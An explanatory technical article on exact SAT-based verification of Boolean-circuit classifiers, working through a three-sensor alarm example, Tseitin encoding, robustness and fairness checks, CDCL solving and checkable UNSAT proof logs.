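# Exact SAT-based verification of Boolean-circuit classifiers: what it guarantees and where scale breaks it

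## Boolean circuits, classifiers and what an exact guarantee is

SAT-based verification is a method for proving that a digital circuit has a stated property on every input it can receive. "SAT" is short for satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A SAT solver is a program that answers this question, and engineers can use one to check a circuit by writing the circuit and the property together as a formula. Researchers have also found ways to train classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, so that the finished model is a circuit. Developers can then use a solver to check a model learned from data, for which they would usually have only test results.

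### Bits, gates and a small alarm

A bit is a value that is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). A logic gate takes one or two bits and produces one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, so it differs from OR only when both inputs are 1.

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of such gates. Each gate works on the circuit's input bits, the outputs of earlier gates, or both, and some of the gates' outputs form the circuit's output. Because it has no loops, the circuit has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. If the output bits encode a class ("digit 7", "loan refused"), the circuit is a classifier. One output bit is enough for two classes, but ten digits need at least four.

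Take an alarm with three sensors, *a*, *b* and *c*. It should go off when at least two of them are on, so that a single broken sensor cannot set it off. Four gates are enough:

- g1 = a AND b
- g2 = a OR b
- g3 = g2 AND c
- y = g1 OR g3

The output y is the alarm. Three bits have eight possible combinations, and a truth table lists them all:

| a | b | c | g1 | g2 | g3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
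| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A property is a precise statement about inputs and outputs that must hold for every allowed input. The alarm's property is "if at least two sensors are on, the alarm is on". Four rows of the table have two or more sensors on, y is 1 in all four, and so the property holds. (It does not cover false alarms. A circuit that always outputs 1 would have this property too, and anyone who wants silence when only one sensor is on must state that separately.)

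Suppose a copy of the circuit has the wrong last gate, y = g1 XOR g3. It can differ from the original only where g1 and g3 are both 1, which happens only in the bottom row. The faulty alarm is therefore right on seven inputs but stays silent on 111, when every sensor is on. The input 111 is a counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the property fails. If the three sensors could never all be on together, 111 would not be an allowed input, and the faulty copy would have the property.

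### How a test misses what a full check finds

A tester who tries seven of the eight inputs, picked at random, has one chance in eight of missing the fault. Choosing the inputs carefully does not necessarily help. The inputs 000, 110 and 011 together drive every gate to 0 at least once and 1 at least once, which seems thorough, but the faulty alarm passes all three tests.

It would also score well on tests, with 87.5 percent over the eight inputs and 99.99 percent on a year of recorded readings in which all three sensors fire together once in ten thousand times. Yet the case it misses is presumably the one where the owner most wants to hear the alarm. A test score is the share of right answers on the inputs tested, and we can't infer anything from it about other inputs without a further assumption.

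Statistical testing assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests. If a circuit fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *N* independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^N$, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds roughly $3/N$. If a million tests all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three inputs in a million fail. This bound still allows some failures, and it no longer holds if the source of inputs changes or an opponent chooses them.

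The well-known real case is Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. A year later the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that it sometimes divided wrongly. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, traced the errors to five missing entries in a lookup table and put the rate at one wrong result in about nine billion random double-precision divisions. A billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Several hours of random divisions checked against a reliable reference would probably have caught it, since the chip could do nine billion in 75 minutes. The error rate also depended heavily on which numbers were divided. When Pratt divided small whole numbers, each reduced by one millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

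Pratt also observed that tests meant to exercise every part of a system can miss mistakes about which parts are reachable, because nobody writes a test for a table entry they believe the machine can never reach. The table was itself a small Boolean circuit that produced 2,048 entries from 11 input bits. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, photographed the chip, read off the circuit's grid of AND and OR terms, and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmlessly. If that is right, comparing all 2,048 entries with Intel's own definition would have found nothing wrong, and Intel needed to check them against the rules of division instead.

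Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both of Intel, write that the company's focus on formal verification of arithmetic circuits dates from the Pentium bug. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe making proof the primary check of the unit that executes instructions in the later Core i7 and dropping coverage-driven testing of that unit. Their main tool was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of fixed bits.

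### Why nobody can simply list the inputs

For the alarm, a truth table is a proof. But each extra input bit doubles the table, so a circuit with *n* input bits needs $2^n$ rows. Twenty bits make about a million rows and thirty make about a billion. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers on all $2^{54}$ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

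Faster hardware has since made that example less extreme, since a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months. Trying every possible image is still infeasible. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size common in research on handwritten digits, has 784 bits, so there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible images. Checking a billion billion of them a second would take about $10^{218}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

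Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply the same point to safety evaluations of AI. Dijkstra's way around this limit was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. His companion essay, *On the reliability of programs*, describes studying the mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

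Suppose at least two of the alarm's sensors are on. If *a* and *b* are both on, then g1 is 1, so y is 1 whatever the value of *c*. Otherwise, *c* and one of *a* and *b* must be on, so g2 is 1, g3 is 1, and y is 1. These two arguments cover four rows. The saving is small here, but in a large circuit one such argument can cover an enormous number of inputs, and a SAT solver is in effect a program for finding such arguments.

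A machine can in principle answer every question about a circuit's behavior, because a circuit has finitely many inputs and always finishes. Programs in general may accept inputs of any length and run forever. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain that it follows from Turing's work on the halting problem that no finite list of passed tests settles a claim that a program never misbehaves, and no method settles every such claim. For circuits, the obstacle is time. Exhaustive search takes about $2^n$ steps, but as Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, this is only the obvious upper bound. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats every fixed exponential rate on 3-SAT, a central form of the satisfiability problem.

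### Verdicts one can rely on

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), it can return proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

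A verifier that answered "inconclusive" to everything would be perfectly sound, which is why soundness alone is cheap. Many fast verifiers for neural networks are sound and incomplete: they reason about a simplified outer envelope of the network's behavior, and when the envelope breaks the property they cannot tell whether the network does. (Usage varies a little. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, defines completeness as the absence of false alarms, which comes to much the same thing if one counts every failure to prove a true property as an alarm.)

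An exact guarantee is a verdict from a sound and complete method about the circuit that actually runs, covering every input the property allows. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this a Boolean guarantee, meaning that either the property holds or the method returns a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the circuit on it. A proof that the property holds is harder to check, but it covers all the allowed inputs, wherever they come from.

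*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) ranks approaches to verification on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and standardized test sets at level 2. Level 8 requires a known bound on how much a finite test run has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Even a bound of zero holds only relative to a model of the world, so a proof about the alarm's four gates does not cover a broken wire from sensor *b*.

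### Robustness, for one input and for all

The alarm's property came from its purpose. For an image classifier nobody can write down in logic what makes a picture a 7, so researchers mostly prove something weaker, that small changes to the input do not change the class. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the standard definitions. Write $f(x)$ for the class of input $x$, and $d(x, x')$ for the distance between two inputs, which for bits can be the number of positions where they differ. The classifier is locally robust at $x$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

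$$\text{for every } x':\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

With a tolerance of one bit, the correct alarm is locally robust at 111, since it stays on if any one sensor switches off. It is not locally robust at 110, because switching off *a* turns the alarm off. For a 784-bit image and a tolerance of five pixels, about 2.5 trillion images fall within the tolerance, so even a single local check needs a faster method than testing each one.

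Local robustness at one picture does not carry over to the next one. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that even a designer who could name all the neighborhoods that matter would face a separate and fairly slow check for each, and that methods which sample neighborhoods instead run faster but yield only a bound. Global robustness makes the demand of every input at once:

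$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } x':\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

A counterexample is now a pair of inputs, such as 110 and 010 for the alarm. Every useful circuit fails this version, because only a classifier that puts all inputs in one class can satisfy it. If we start with an input from one class and flip one bit at a time until we reach an input from another, the class must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step violate the property.

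Athavale and colleagues therefore require agreement only when the classifier is confident about at least one of the two inputs. With a confidence score $\mathrm{conf}(x)$ and a threshold $\kappa$, the property becomes

$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } x':\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

If the alarm's confidence is the share of sensors that agree with its verdict, it is 1 at 000 and 111 and two thirds everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.9 and a tolerance of one bit, the correct alarm is globally robust. But if the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property holds trivially, so proving it is useless.

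### The question for trained circuits

Some classifiers are now built as Boolean circuits, which makes exact verification relevant beyond chip design. The question is whether a circuit classifier can have guarantees that an ordinary neural network cannot, and up to what size. The difference is probably more in the computation required than in the kind of guarantee possible. A neural network on a digital computer also turns bits into bits, so in principle it is a circuit too, but an enormous one, full of multiplications and rounding. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 percent guarantee under stated assumptions, and strong assurances of this kind about frontier AI systems as beyond the methods available at the time.

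In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers made of two-input gates, in three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. They then used a SAT solver to search for pairs of people who differed in a sensitive attribute such as gender and received different predictions, at least one of them with high confidence. On four of the five datasets, the solver finished checking every model, up to about 900 gates, within an eight-hour limit. On the fifth, a set of 1,000 German credit records, it ran out of time on most models with 450 or more gates, so gate count alone does not determine whether exact checking is feasible.

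## Turning a question about a circuit into a satisfiability problem

A SAT solver looks for one assignment that makes a formula true, but a property has to hold on every allowed input, so we give the solver the property's negation. For example, to check that "whenever at least two sensors are on, the alarm is on", the solver searches for an input with at least two sensors on and the alarm off. The property holds exactly when no such input exists.

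Most properties have a precondition *P*, which picks out the allowed inputs, and a conclusion *Q* about the output. The formula for the solver is then

$$\text{circuit} \;\text{ AND }\; P \;\text{ AND NOT }\; Q,$$

where "circuit" stands for the statement that every gate's output is right for its inputs. An assignment that makes the whole formula true contains a counterexample. If there is no such assignment, the solver returns UNSAT, short for unsatisfiable, and the property holds on every allowed input. The logician Grigori Tseitin used the same detour long before anyone applied it to chips. Tseitin (1968), in *On the Complexity of Derivation in Propositional Calculus*, established that a formula is always true by showing that its negation leads to a contradiction.

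If *P* is too loose, the solver may return an input that could never occur, which is easy to notice. If *P* is too strict, UNSAT covers fewer inputs than the engineer thinks, and if *P* contradicts itself, the result is UNSAT whatever *Q* is. An easy safeguard is to leave out NOT *Q* and check that the remaining formula is satisfiable. In their fairness checks, Kresse and colleagues similarly confirmed that some input reaches each confidence threshold they found.

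### One variable for each gate

Most solvers read formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. Each clause rules out one combination of values for its variables. For example, (¬a ∨ b), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", is false only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

Any formula has an equivalent in CNF over the same variables, but it can be enormous. Aalto University's *CNF Translations* gives the example

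$$(x_1 \text{ AND } y_1) \;\text{ OR }\; (x_2 \text{ AND } y_2) \;\text{ OR } \dots \text{ OR }\; (x_n \text{ AND } y_n).$$

Its CNF needs a clause for every way of picking one variable from each pair, so $n$ pairs require $2^n$ clauses, or about a billion when $n = 30$.

Tseitin avoided this growth by giving every intermediate result a variable of its own. For a circuit, this means one new variable per gate, plus a few clauses that tie the variable to the gate's inputs. This is the Tseitin encoding. If *x* is the output of a gate with inputs *a* and *b*, the clauses are:

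| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| x = a AND b | (¬x ∨ a), (¬x ∨ b), (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) |
| x = a OR b | (x ∨ ¬a), (x ∨ ¬b), (¬x ∨ a ∨ b) |
| x = a XOR b | (¬x ∨ a ∨ b), (¬x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (x ∨ ¬a ∨ b), (x ∨ a ∨ ¬b) |

For AND, the first two clauses stop *x* from being 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the third stops it from being 0 when they are. A gate's two inputs and output have eight possible combinations of values. The output is wrong in four of them, so four clauses, one per wrong combination, are enough for any two-input gate. XOR needs all four, but AND and OR need only three because a two-variable clause such as (¬x ∨ a) rules out two wrong combinations at once.

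A circuit with *G* such gates therefore turns into at most 4*G* clauses, and a circuit twice as large gives a formula about twice as long. For the largest networks that Kresse and colleagues trained, with about 900 gates, this comes to at most 3,600 clauses for one copy of the gates. (The time to solve the formula need not grow linearly at all.)

The extra variables do not change the answer, because once the inputs have values, the gate clauses allow only one value for each gate.

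### The alarm in sixteen clauses

The alarm has three inputs and four gates, so its formula has seven variables: *a*, *b*, *c*, g1, g2, g3 and y. To check that the alarm is on whenever at least two sensors are on, the solver needs these clauses:

| Part of the formula | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = a AND b | (¬g1 ∨ a), (¬g1 ∨ b), (g1 ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) | 3 |
| g2 = a OR b | (g2 ∨ ¬a), (g2 ∨ ¬b), (¬g2 ∨ a ∨ b) | 3 |
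| g3 = g2 AND c | (¬g3 ∨ g2), (¬g3 ∨ c), (g3 ∨ ¬g2 ∨ ¬c) | 3 |
| y = g1 OR g3 | (y ∨ ¬g1), (y ∨ ¬g3), (¬y ∨ g1 ∨ g3) | 3 |
| At least two sensors are on | (a ∨ b), (a ∨ c), (b ∨ c) | 3 |
| The alarm is off | (¬y) | 1 |

Each of the three precondition clauses forbids one pair of sensors from both being off, so together they require at least two sensors to be on. No assignment satisfies all sixteen clauses, which agrees with the truth table.

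The faulty copy has an XOR as its last gate, so encoding y now takes four clauses and the total is 17. This formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, with y at 0 and the other six variables at 1. Its input is 111, the counterexample from before. The assignment also contains the gate values, so an engineer can see that both inputs to the last gate, g1 and g3, were 1.

The correct alarm's formula can be shorter still. Eén and Sörensson (2006), in *Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT*, describe a known refinement that drops clauses according to how a gate affects the final output. Here we only need to know whether y can be 0. Setting g1 to 1 when a or b is 0 would only make that harder, so the clauses that prevent it, (¬g1 ∨ a) and (¬g1 ∨ b), are unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the refinement drops six of the twelve gate clauses. It drops only two in the faulty alarm, because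 raising one input of an XOR may turn its output either on or off. A small drawback, noted by Iser and Schreiber (2026) in *Practical SAT Solving*, is that the shorter formula can have additional satisfying assignments. The input bits are still a genuine counterexample, but the gate values may not be the ones the circuit would compute.

### Two circuits, or one circuit twice

Chip designers often need to know whether two circuits compute the same function, for example after a program has simplified one of them. They join the two into a circuit called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, an XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and OR gates combine the comparisons into one bit. That bit is 1 exactly when the circuits' outputs differ. TU Graz's *Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2023) explains that the circuits are equivalent if and only if the formula requiring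 that bit to be 1 is UNSAT.

A miter of the correct and the faulty alarm has twelve variables: three shared inputs, four gates in each half and one XOR. It has 30 clauses, with 12 from the correct alarm, 13 from the faulty one and 4 from the XOR. The remaining clause requires the XOR's output to be 1. Only the input 111 satisfies all the clauses. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues propose the same comparison for checking whether a neural network still gives the same answers after being shrunk to fit a small device.

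The second half of a miter can also be a circuit that checks a property. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) attach a small checker circuit to all of a network's inputs and outputs. Its single output bit is 1 whenever the network produces an unwanted result, such as classifying an image as both a priority road sign and a stop sign with high confidence. Because the checker is also made of gates, the Tseitin encoding translates it together with the network.

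The translation loses explicit information about which variables are inputs and which are gate outputs. *Clausal Congruence Closure* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a miter of two identical circuits. It is obvious from the circuit diagram that the two halves can never disagree, but much less obvious from the clauses.

Global robustness involves two inputs to the same circuit. To check it, an engineer writes the circuit into the formula twice, with separate variables for each copy, and adds clauses relating the two inputs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) used this technique, called self-composition, for confidentiality in *Secure information flow by self-composition*. A program leaks if two runs that differ only in a secret can produce different public outputs.

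For the alarm, we use the same one-bit tolerance and 0.9 confidence threshold as before. The variables of the second copy are *a′*, *b′*, *c′* and so on.

- The two copies of the gates give 24 clauses.
- Three XOR gates compare *a* with *a′*, *b* with *b′* and *c* with *c′*. They add 12 clauses, and 3 more forbid any two of these XORs from being 1 together.
- Only 000 and 111 have a confidence above 0.9, so 3 clauses, (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬c ∨ a), make the first input's bits all equal.
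- The last 2 clauses, (y ∨ y′) and (¬y ∨ ¬y′), make the outputs differ.

These 44 clauses are unsatisfiable, as expected. Without the three confidence clauses, the formula is satisfiable, and a solver could return the pair 110 and 010.

Checking local robustness needs only one copy of the circuit, because the original input and its class are already known. Narodytska and colleagues let every pixel of a given image change by up to *ε*, add clauses that keep each pixel within the valid range, and require the predicted class to differ from the true one.

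### Numbers and categories as bits

The alarm's inputs were already bits, but a person's age or marital status has to be encoded as bits. Kresse and colleagues use a thermometer code for numbers. The designer chooses a series of boundaries, and each bit is 1 if the number is at or above its boundary. With boundaries at 25, 35, 45 and 55, an age of 40 becomes 1100 and an age of 60 becomes 1111.

A valid thermometer code never has a 1 after a 0. Only five of the sixteen four-bit patterns are valid, and three clauses exclude the others: (¬t2 ∨ t1), (¬t3 ∨ t2) and (¬t4 ∨ t3). Two valid codes differ in as many bits as there are boundaries between their values, so closeness is easy to express. Two codes *t* and *t′* are within one bit of each other if, whenever a bit of one is 1, the previous bit of the other is also 1. This takes six clauses for four-bit codes. In the robustness checks, the tolerance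 applies to each number separately, so a person's age and working hours can shift at the same time.

A one-hot code represents a categorical feature with one bit per possible value, and exactly one bit is set to 1. A marital status with four values takes four bits. One clause requires at least one of them to be 1, and six clauses, one for each pair, forbid two 1s. With 50 values, there are 1,225 pairs. Iser and Schreiber describe an alternative to the pairwise clauses that uses extra variables to record whether a 1 has already appeared earlier in the sequence of bits. It takes 3*n* − 4 clauses for *n* values, so 50 values need 146 clauses and 49 extra variables.

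Without these clauses, a solver could return a "person" who is both married and single. The clauses also make it simple to write a fairness check, which requires the two copies to have different one-hot codes for the sensitive attribute, identical codes for every other categorical attribute, and numbers that differ by no more than the tolerance.

### Popcounts and the winning class

The final layer of a logic gate network, the kind of classifier Kresse and colleagues use, has a block of output bits for each class. The score of a class is its popcount, the number of 1s in its block, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The formula has to express this counting and comparing in clauses.

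One way to count the 1s in a block of bits is to use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that moves all the 1s to the front. Each comparator takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND, which puts a 1 before a 0. After sorting, the first bit is 1 if the block had at least one 1, the second is 1 if it had at least two, and so on.

The alarm consists of four of the six gates in a three-bit sorting network. The network's first comparator takes *a* and *b* and outputs g2 and g1. The second takes g2 and *c* and outputs "at least one sensor is on" and g3. The third takes g1 and g3 and outputs y ("at least two are on") and "all three are on".

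Now suppose a classifier has two classes with three output bits each. On some input the block of class 1 is 101 and the block of class 2 is 010. Sorted, they are 110 and 100. If the sorted bits are $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for class 1 and $q_1, q_2, q_3$ for class 2, then

- class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 if $p_k$ is 1 wherever $q_k$ is 1, and
- class 1 scores strictly higher if, at some position, $p_k$ is 1 and $q_k$ is 0.

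Here the second position settles it, and class 1 wins by two to one.

With more classes, Kresse and colleagues introduce a variable $w_c$ for "class *c* wins" and require that the two copies have different winners. The variable must be 1 exactly when class *c* wins. If $w_c = 1$ only implied that class *c* wins, a solver could set all these variables to 0 and satisfy the requirement for any two inputs, even two with the same class. The formula they print contains only this implication, but their program must have included the converse, because without it no check could have returned UNSAT at a confidence level that some input reaches.

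Confidence is the winner's score divided by the total number of 1s in all blocks. Because the threshold *κ* is a constant, confidence can be compared with it without division. Another sorting network sorts all the output bits together to give the total. For each possible total *i*, a clause requires that if there are at least *i* 1s overall, some class has more than *κi* of them. In the example, the winner has 2 of the 3 ones, which passes with *κ* = 0.6 (more than 1.8 needed) and fails with *κ* = 0.7 (more than 2.1 needed).

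Adding up the bits in binary would take fewer gates than sorting them. Eén and Sörensson put the size of an adder circuit for *n* bits at order *n* and that of a sorting network at order $n \log^2 n$. They still expected sorting to suit solvers better, partly because adders contain many XORs. They give the example of six bits, at least four of which must be 1. If two are 0, the other four must be 1. A solver's simplest kind of deduction derives this from the sorting network's clauses but not from the adder's.

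A binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values, requires counting at every neuron. According to Cheng and colleagues, each neuron compares its input bits with its weights, counts the matches, and outputs 1 if at least half of them match. Narodytska and colleagues encode these counts with sequential counters, which go through the bits one at a time and keep a variable for "at least *p* of the first *j* bits are 1". Comparing two classes is easier here than in a logic gate network. Both scores are sums over the same bits, so the bits on which the two classes have the same weight cancel out, leaving one count to compare with a constant. But the formulas are large, averaging about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for a network with one layer of 200 neurons, three of 100, and an output layer.

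### What the designer settles before the proof

Every step so far is exact. The gate clauses allow only the values the circuit computes, and the sorted bits give the true count. Replacing the sorting networks with counters can change how long the solver takes, but not the answer.

The designer's earlier choices affect what the answer means, and the number of buckets is probably the most important. Kresse and colleagues divided each number into at most 20 buckets, and into only 5 for the German credit records, which have more features. With the age boundaries above, the circuit receives the same input for 36 and 44, so no check can find a difference between them. A tolerance of one bit covers a change from 34 to 35, but also one from 25 to 44. The formula also excludes the program that turns ages into bits, so the proof would not reveal a mistake in that program.

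Even the rule for ties matters. The encoding of Kresse and colleagues gives a tie to the class with the higher number, while argmax, the standard function for picking the largest value in the Python library NumPy, returns the first of several equal maxima. If someone deployed the same gates but used argmax to choose the winner, the proof would be about a slightly different classifier.

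## How a solver finds a counterexample or proves there is none

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values for some variables, works out what follows, and, when a guess fails, adds a clause recording the reason. These clauses let it avoid going through the whole truth table.

### The steps of the search

A literal is a variable or its negation. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause in the same way. The solver repeats this step until no more literals are forced, a process called unit propagation.

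If some variables have no value yet, the solver makes a decision by picking one and guessing its value. Solvers usually pick variables that took part in recent conflicts. Propagation then starts again. If every variable gets a value and every clause is true, the formula is satisfiable. If all the literals of some clause are false, there is a conflict.

The solver traces the conflict back to the assignments that caused it and adds a learned clause that forbids that combination. The formula implies this clause, so adding it rules out no satisfying assignment.

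The solver then backjumps. Suppose it has made 40 decisions, and the learned clause contains one variable set after decision 40 and others set after decision 3 or earlier. Decisions 4 to 39 had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver undoes every assignment from decision 4 onward, and the learned clause then forces the variable set after decision 40 to take the opposite value. A solver that went back only one decision at a time could repeat the same mistake for many combinations of the irrelevant decisions. If a conflict arises when there is no decision left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

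Solvers also restart from time to time, dropping all current decisions but keeping the learned clauses, because an unlucky early guess can keep the search in an unproductive region. Between stretches of search, they simplify the formula by deleting clauses that are already true or that a shorter clause makes redundant, eliminating variables, and discarding learned clauses that have been little use.

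### The alarm again

We number the alarm's sixteen clauses in the order of the earlier table, so clause 1 is (¬g1 ∨ a) and clause 16 is (¬y), which means "the alarm is off". The solver takes its first three steps without guessing, then guesses that *a* is 1.

| Clause used | Result |
|---|---|
| 16: (¬y) | y = 0 |
| 10: (y ∨ ¬g1) | g1 = 0 |
| 11: (y ∨ ¬g3) | g3 = 0 |
| none (decision) | a = 1 |
| 3: (g1 ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) | b = 0 |
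| 4: (g2 ∨ ¬a) | g2 = 1 |
| 15: (b ∨ c) | c = 1 |
| 9: (g3 ∨ ¬g2 ∨ ¬c) | conflict |

If sensor *a* is on and the alarm is silent, then *b* must be off, because *a* and *b* together would trigger the alarm. At least two sensors are on, so *c* must be on. But *a* and *c* together would also trigger the alarm.

To find the learned clause, the solver starts from the broken clause and replaces each forced literal with the literals that forced it. Clause 9 contains ¬c, and clause 15 forced c, so combining the two gives (g3 ∨ ¬g2 ∨ b). Clause 3 forced b to 0, and combining it with this result gives (g3 ∨ ¬g2 ∨ g1 ∨ ¬a). Clause 4 removes ¬g2, which leaves (g3 ∨ g1 ∨ ¬a). Since g1 and g3 are forced to 0 without any guess, the solver drops them and learns (¬a).

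This becomes clause 17, and the solver undoes its only decision. Now *a* is 0, so clauses 13 and 14 force *b* and *c* to 1, clause 5 forces g2 to 1, and clause 9 is false again. No decision remains to undo, so the solver returns UNSAT. The two conflicts together used ten of the sixteen clauses. The other six are exactly the ones that the refinement described by Eén and Sörensson would have dropped.

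In the faulty copy, the last gate is an XOR. With y at 0, the gate's clauses imply only that g1 and g3 are equal, so propagation stops early. The solver again decides that *a* is 1, which forces g2 to 1 and nothing else. If it next tries *b* = 0, then g1 and g3 are 0, *c* has to be 1, and clause 9 is false. This time the solver learns the clause (b ∨ ¬g2). It goes back to its first decision, where g2 is still 1, and the learned clause forces *b* to 1. That makes g1 equal to 1, so g3 and *c* are 1 as well. Every clause is now true, and the solver has found the counterexample 111.

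### Why UNSAT is harder to trust

Running the faulty circuit once on input 111 confirms the counterexample, even if the solver has bugs. An UNSAT verdict can't be checked this way, and if it is wrong, a faulty circuit is accepted as proved correct.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong verdicts of this kind from four solvers for richer logics than plain SAT, including the widely used z3. One of the formulas requires a subset *B* of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. The whole set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets both conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration.

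A solver can, however, record its reasoning for another program to check. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track of this annual contest to provide a proof file for an UNSAT answer, but only an assignment for a satisfiable one.

### Proof logs

The simplest proof log is a list of the learned clauses in the order the solver derived them. It ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The alarm's log has two entries, (¬a) and the empty clause.

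To check an entry, the checker sets all the entry's literals to false and runs unit propagation, which must end in a conflict. For (¬a), it sets *a* = 1 and reaches the same conflict as the solver. This check, called reverse unit propagation, requires no guessing, but the checker still has to search for the clauses that propagate.

The widely used DRAT format allows such a list to include deletions, so that the checker can discard clauses the solver has dropped. It also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, such as clauses that define a new variable. Solvers need these clauses for some simplifications.

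LRAT also gives each entry a number and a list of hints, the clauses to use and in what order. For the alarm:

| New clause | Hints |
|---|---|
| 17: (¬a) | 16, 10, 11, 3, 4, 15, 9 |
| 18: empty | 16, 10, 11, 17, 13, 14, 5, 9 |

The checker no longer searches. For clause 17, it goes through the hints, each of which forces one value except the last, which turns out to be false. A program that only follows such a list can be short enough for its developers to prove it correct with a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Verified LRAT checkers include cake_lpr, lrat_isa and one that comes with the proof assistant Lean.

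This extra care is worthwhile because unverified checkers have bugs too. The well-known checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes the literal −010 to mean −8. Philipp used this bug to make it accept a "proof" that a satisfiable two-clause formula is unsatisfiable. Its companion program lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no hints. AI agents wrote Philipp's checkers, and two different verification tools proved them correct. These checkers rejected every bad proof. Verification need not make checking slow, since the faster of them matched the fastest unverified checker in the comparison on one processor thread.

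### Proofs of hundreds of terabytes

The largest published proofs come from mathematics. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that however the natural numbers are divided into two parts, at least one part contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the computation and ran a verified checker on the result. Solving took 508 days of processor time, adding hints to the proof took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

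Checking has since become much faster relative to solving. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, checked 174 terabytes of proofs for the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. The checker read each proof while the solver was still writing it, so none had to be stored. Szeider put the checking at roughly a fifth of the solving time. On another problem, with 25.9 terabytes of proofs, checking took 1,087 hours and solving took 4,045. These problems differ from the one in 2016, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop from five times the solving effort to about a quarter.

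A short formula does not guarantee a short proof. Szeider also verified that if you color every line between 18 points red or blue, some four points have all their connecting lines in one color. The plain encoding has 153 variables and 6,120 clauses, but the proofs filled 85.5 gigabytes. By comparison, two copies of Kresse and colleagues' largest network might need about 7,200 clauses for their gates. For some families of formulas, even the shortest proof of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Trained circuits of that size may be far easier to verify, and most of those that Kresse and colleagues checked were.

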